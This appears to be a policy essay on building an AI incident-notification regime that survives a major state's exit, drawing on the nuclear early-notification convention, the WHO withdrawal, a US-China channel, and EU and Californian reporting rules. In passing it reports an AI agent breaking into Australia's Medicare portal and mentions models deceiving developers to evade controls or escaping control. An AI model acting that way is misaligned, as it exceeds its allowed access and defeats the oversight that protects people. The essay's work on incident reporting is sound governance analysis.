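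A leading state needs information from smaller countries too. If criminals use an American model to attack hospitals in Kenya, the developer may see only harmless-looking requests, while Kenyan officials see the damage. A report from those officials could help the company stop the attackers before they target American hospitals. The US government could also learn from such a report that someone is using stolen American model weights.

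This makes the United States less likely to refuse all exchange of AI warnings than the administration's speeches suggest. It does not make the United States likely to join a global regime, because Washington can ask for such reports country by country, as it now does with outbreaks. Smaller states would have some bargaining power in those talks, since they hold evidence that the developers lack. But each would have to negotiate its own terms, and a country with little evidence to offer might get no warnings in return.

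## Can a notification regime be built to survive the exit of a major state?

Good design can keep an alert system running after a major state leaves and make leaving slower and less tempting, but it cannot force a government to give a warning it has decided to withhold. Designers have at least seven choices to make, and some of them conflict.

### A treaty that belongs to no agency

When the United States left WHO, its duty to report outbreaks became legally uncertain. An AI regime could avoid this by putting the duty to notify in a treaty that doesn't depend on membership of any organisation.

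Nuclear safety has had such a treaty for forty years. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and detectors in Sweden picked up the radiation before Moscow announced the accident. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification five months later. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (text reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to give notice "forthwith" if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The state must then report what it knows about the cause, the size of the release and where the material is heading. Every party keeps a contact point open at all hours.

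A state may warn the affected countries directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also passes the warning on to affected countries outside the convention. States could therefore still warn each other if the agency lost its staff or funding.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including the United States, China, Russia and four international organisations, one of which is WHO.

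The convention's record is mixed. After the earthquake that struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the IAEA's seismic centre alerted its emergency staff within an hour, and they contacted the office that Japan had designated. According to IAEA (2011), other governments could read the first Japanese message two hours and twenty minutes after the earthquake. But Japan reported the Fukushima accident under Article 3, under which reporting is voluntary. The system worked because Japan was willing to share information and the IAEA knew which office to contact.

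The system failed in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium and none of the 43 countries in the region that the IAEA asked reported an accident that could explain it. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) compared ruthenium from an air filter in Vienna with fuel from different kinds of reactor. The ruthenium from Vienna matched spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian reactor, and they concluded that the release most likely happened at the Mayak reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, which Russian authorities have repeatedly denied. If Hopp and colleagues are right, Russia hid a large release while remaining a party to the convention.

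A separate treaty would have changed the legal side of the WHO case more than the practical side. The health regulations have their own list of parties, but nearly all of those states joined through WHO. Under a fully separate treaty, leaving WHO would not have affected the duty to report, and the United States would have had to withdraw from the treaty as well. It might have done so. Still, it remains a party to the nuclear convention, even though the current administration has announced withdrawals from dozens of other bodies.

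The nuclear precedent is least reassuring on detection. The wind carried the ruthenium abroad, and 176 measuring stations in 29 countries contributed data on it, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. Stolen model weights leave nothing comparable for other countries to measure. However, under Article 8 of the convention, a party can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system if it has no nuclear activities of its own and borders a nuclear state outside the convention. An AI treaty could similarly help countries without AI developers recognise attacks by foreign models. This would help with break-ins, where the victim has some evidence, but not with failures inside a foreign company.

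### Warnings without instructions

The nuclear convention requires warnings but leaves each government to decide how to respond. A separate treaty covers help after an accident, and in 2011 Japan shared information without invoking that treaty. An AI regime could also separate warning from response. Governments would have to warn each other if someone stole a model's weights, but each would decide for itself whether to block a service, disconnect a network or do nothing.

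Limiting WHO to passing on warnings would have removed most of what Kennedy and Rubio objected to in the 2024 amendments. It might not have kept the United States in WHO, because the administration complained mainly about WHO's conduct during COVID-19. An agency with this narrower role can still pass on warnings late or praise a government for openness it has not shown.

A warnings-only treaty gives states less reason to report, because a country that reports an AI attack might get nothing except embarrassment. A second, optional agreement on technical help would restore some of the incentive without requiring every member to join.

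### Consent by signature instead of silence

Under the health regulations, a government that misses the deadline for rejecting an amendment is bound by it. An AI treaty could instead bind only the states that expressly accept it. Critics could not then complain that a country had taken on new duties by saying nothing.

This need not delay the start of the regime. The nuclear convention required the consent of only three states, whereas the Pandemic Agreement needs 60 ratifications. A government could consent to the nuclear convention by signature alone if its own law allowed this. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the day of adoption, according to the United Nations Treaty Series (1986), and the convention entered into force a month later. States could also declare that they would apply it provisionally while they completed their domestic procedures.

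Coverage grows much more slowly. Verdragenbank's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined only in 2025. After almost four decades the convention has 132 states, compared with 197 for the health regulations. Slow growth may matter less for AI at first, since the most capable models come from few countries, but an incident can cause damage anywhere.

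If the 2024 amendments had bound only states that expressly accepted them, the United States could have found it harder or easier to stay out. Biden could have tried to accept them before he left office, and Trump would then have had to cancel a commitment rather than reject the amendments by a deadline. But accepting them without a Senate vote would have provoked much the same objection about sovereignty. If Biden had not acted, the United States would have stayed out without having to send a rejection letter.

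The harder problem for AI is keeping the rules current. A list of dangerous incidents written in 2026 could be out of date by 2028. Amendments to the nuclear convention must be adopted by two-thirds of the parties and then bind only those that accept them. Under the same rule, parties to an AI agreement could soon be working from different lists. One compromise is to require express consent to join, but let later changes to technical lists take effect for every party that doesn't object, as the Pandemic Agreement does for some of its annexes. That brings back part of the sovereignty objection, but only for states that agreed to this procedure when they joined.

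### Exit terms written in advance

A treaty should settle at least three things about departure: how much notice a state must give, what happens to unpaid dues, and which duties continue afterwards. The nuclear convention settles only the first, by letting a state leave on one year's written notice. It sets no dues, and it does not mention accidents that happen before the exit but come to light later.

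For AI, that last gap could be serious. OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, and the company recorded the incident in August. Suppose the United States had belonged to an AI notification regime and its exit had taken effect in July. Washington could have argued that the duty to report began only when somebody discovered the break-in, after the US exit. Australia could have replied that, under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, leaving a treaty doesn't cancel obligations that arose earlier. The treaty could prevent this argument with one sentence stating that the duty to report covers every incident that began before the exit date, whenever anyone discovers it.

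The treaty should also state whether payment is a condition of leaving or a debt that remains afterward. The condition Congress wrote in 1948 could be read either way. For an alert system, a debt seems better. If payment is a condition, a government that leaves without paying remains a member in name only, and its former partners cannot be sure which duties it still accepts. WHO's approach makes it easier for a country to return, but a treaty can do the same by letting a former party rejoin by letter.

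Clear terms would have answered the questions Tedros put to WHO's members, but they would not have stopped the United States from recalling its staff and ending its payments during the notice year. Strict terms can also deter states from joining. A leading AI state might accept a treaty with a one-year notice period but refuse the same treaty with a three-year one.

### Money that no single member controls

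The WHO case shows why limiting each state's dues is not enough, since most of the American money was voluntary. Total American payments came to about a quarter of what WHO had originally planned to spend in 2026–2027. To protect WHO from an American exit, its members would have had to limit how much of its core work could depend on any one donor, or build a reserve large enough to replace that donor's money for a year or two.

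An AI alert office could survive the exit of a major state more easily than WHO because it would need only a small staff, secure communications and some technical experts, not clinics or vaccine stocks. The nuclear notification convention does not even create a new secretariat. Each state maintains its own contact point, and the IAEA handles the messages alongside its other work.

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the opposite approach. The UN gave the Global Dialogue, its new forum on AI, no new money from its regular budget, so the paper says the forum relies on voluntary contributions and help from existing organisations. That is tolerable for a yearly meeting, but an office that has to answer messages at any hour needs steadier funding.

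Limiting each donor's share means that other members must pay more or accept a smaller office. A levy on AI developers would not solve the problem, because most of the largest ones are in the same two countries, and a government that left could forbid its companies to pay. Stable funding would keep the office staffed to receive warnings, but governments would still have to send them.

### Starting with two governments

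The bilateral channel the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could be the start of a larger notification regime. Karson and Koh recommend using such a channel for routine messages so that it works in an emergency. They would limit it to dangers both countries share, such as malfunctions, theft by outsiders and loss of control, and use other channels for messages about hostile acts by either state.

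Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, point to the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They find that the two countries can sustain such talks if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some benefit. But bilateral arrangements like this one are fragile. China cancelled the talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

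A channel between two governments is the arrangement least able to survive an exit, because it ends if either leaves. Its advantage is that both are more likely to join.

It would also need capable people on both sides. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and authorise action. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues for modest expectations and regular contact between technical experts. Those contacts might outlast a political quarrel, as some between American health officials and WHO did, but only if both governments allowed it.

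A relay clause could let other countries benefit from the channel too. Under the nuclear convention, the IAEA must forward a warning to every state that the accident may physically affect, and the state that sends the warning can ask for the details to stay confidential. The United States and China could promise to pass on what others need to protect themselves, such as the signs of a particular attack, without revealing which company had failed or how. But each would probably tell the other less if it expected the information to be passed on.

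A notification regime could also start with a small group of countries. The 2026 G7 summit in France discussed incident sharing, and France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the talks, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A group like this could keep working after one member left. Camelli and de Mooij object that rules made by small groups reflect the power of the few countries with advanced AI. They report that 118 countries take no part in existing international AI initiatives. A group that wants those countries to join later would be wise to share some of its warnings with them now.

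The WHO case offers little support for relying on separate bilateral agreements. The United States has tried to replace WHO with them, but it didn't learn of Ebola in Congo any earlier as a result. For AI emergencies, a US-China channel would at least connect the two governments most likely to have the information.

### Duties on companies that want to sell

The options so far all depend on governments agreeing to report. A government with a large market can also impose duties directly on developers, wherever they are based. If the United States left an AI treaty, an American company selling its models in Europe would still have to follow European rules.

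The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, under duties that have applied since August 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accompanying code of practice gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, with other deadlines for other harms. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show another way that it complies with the Act. The code also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less afraid to send one.

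California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, ordinarily requires incident reports within 15 days, but within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit. Zhang and colleagues note that, despite a December 2025 executive order, the federal government generally cannot override such state laws without an act of Congress. The two states' reporting duties could therefore outlast a federal decision to leave an international regime.

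EU law gives these reports a clearer route across borders than Californian law does. Inside the EU, a report to the AI Office can inform authorities in all 27 member states. Article 78 of the AI Act also permits, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have agreements that protect confidentiality. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the federal government and to its own legislature, governor and agencies. It does not list foreign governments, so a Californian report would probably have to reach Australia or Kenya through the federal government, and that route would be blocked if the federal government had left the regime.

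The rules would also miss many incidents, because most of their triggers require actual harm. Gomez and colleagues identify only one trigger in SB 53 that clearly does not. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around its controls. SB 53 also judges each incident alone, so a hundred small attacks with a common cause might never count as a single large incident. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to add up related computer failures, and AI rules could do the same.

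Ortega suggests a broader trigger. Before releasing a model, its developer would write a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any later event that weakened the argument would count as an incident, even if it hurt no one. This would catch many near misses, but it depends on the developer writing a specific and honest argument.

Regulators who rely on market access also have less power over models that a company never sells. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal, for example, was one OpenAI was using internally. A developer that disliked the rules could also withdraw its product from Europe, though losing such a large market would be expensive.

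This arrangement has no close counterpart in the WHO case. A European regulator cannot order a hospital in Nebraska to report a patient, because the hospital sells nothing in Europe. The WHO outbreak network that some American states joined is the nearest equivalent, but it cannot replace official notices. For AI, a narrow commercial route around an unwilling government already exists.

### Would such a regime be too weak to help?

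A critic could object that if a regime requires so little that no great power would bother to leave, governments may report only what they would have disclosed anyway. The nuclear convention is good evidence for this. Its list of covered activities does not include nuclear weapons, which probably made the convention easier for the nuclear powers to accept. An affected state can ask for more information, but the other side has to answer only as far as is "reasonably practicable". Nobody reported the 2017 ruthenium release.

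The usual reply is that a weak regime can grow, but this requires governments to agree on the danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's first safeguards, which check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The safeguards are now extensive and intrusive, and 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use nuclear precedents, reports the objection that AI has no equivalent of Hiroshima, which gave countries a shared view of the risk. The early notification convention also followed an accident that nobody could deny.

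A weak AI notification regime would probably be useful for accidents that a government wants help with or fears others will mistake for an attack. It would do little about failures that a government wants to hide. The regime would still be worth having, because the accidents it helps with could include some very dangerous ones, but other countries should keep monitoring for incidents themselves.

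### Which choices conflict?

The sharpest conflict is between imposing duties on companies and keeping the US involved. The US administration objects to foreign control over American AI. If the EU collected reports from American developers and shared them widely, the administration might see this as the kind of global governance it has rejected and refuse to join even a modest treaty. But if the EU kept the reports to itself, other countries would gain little.

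A relay clause creates a similar problem between the United States and China. Third countries need the warnings, but each additional recipient gives the sender another reason to leave something out. Limiting the relayed message to technical signs of an attack is probably the best compromise, though third countries would then learn little about a model that had escaped its developer's control.

Making the alert office independent also costs more. An existing agency could run it cheaply, but that agency's budget cuts and political quarrels would then affect the office. Letting states warn each other directly, as the nuclear convention does, reduces this risk without requiring a large new organisation.

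Most of the other choices are reasonably compatible. Governments could agree on a short treaty that requires only warnings, binds only the states that accept it and specifies what they owe after leaving. Europe and California could maintain their own reporting duties whether or not the United States joined. This arrangement would still work badly if China joined and then concealed its incidents. To guard against this, members would need a firm right to ask questions and some way to check the answers, which are among the things a great power is least likely to grant.
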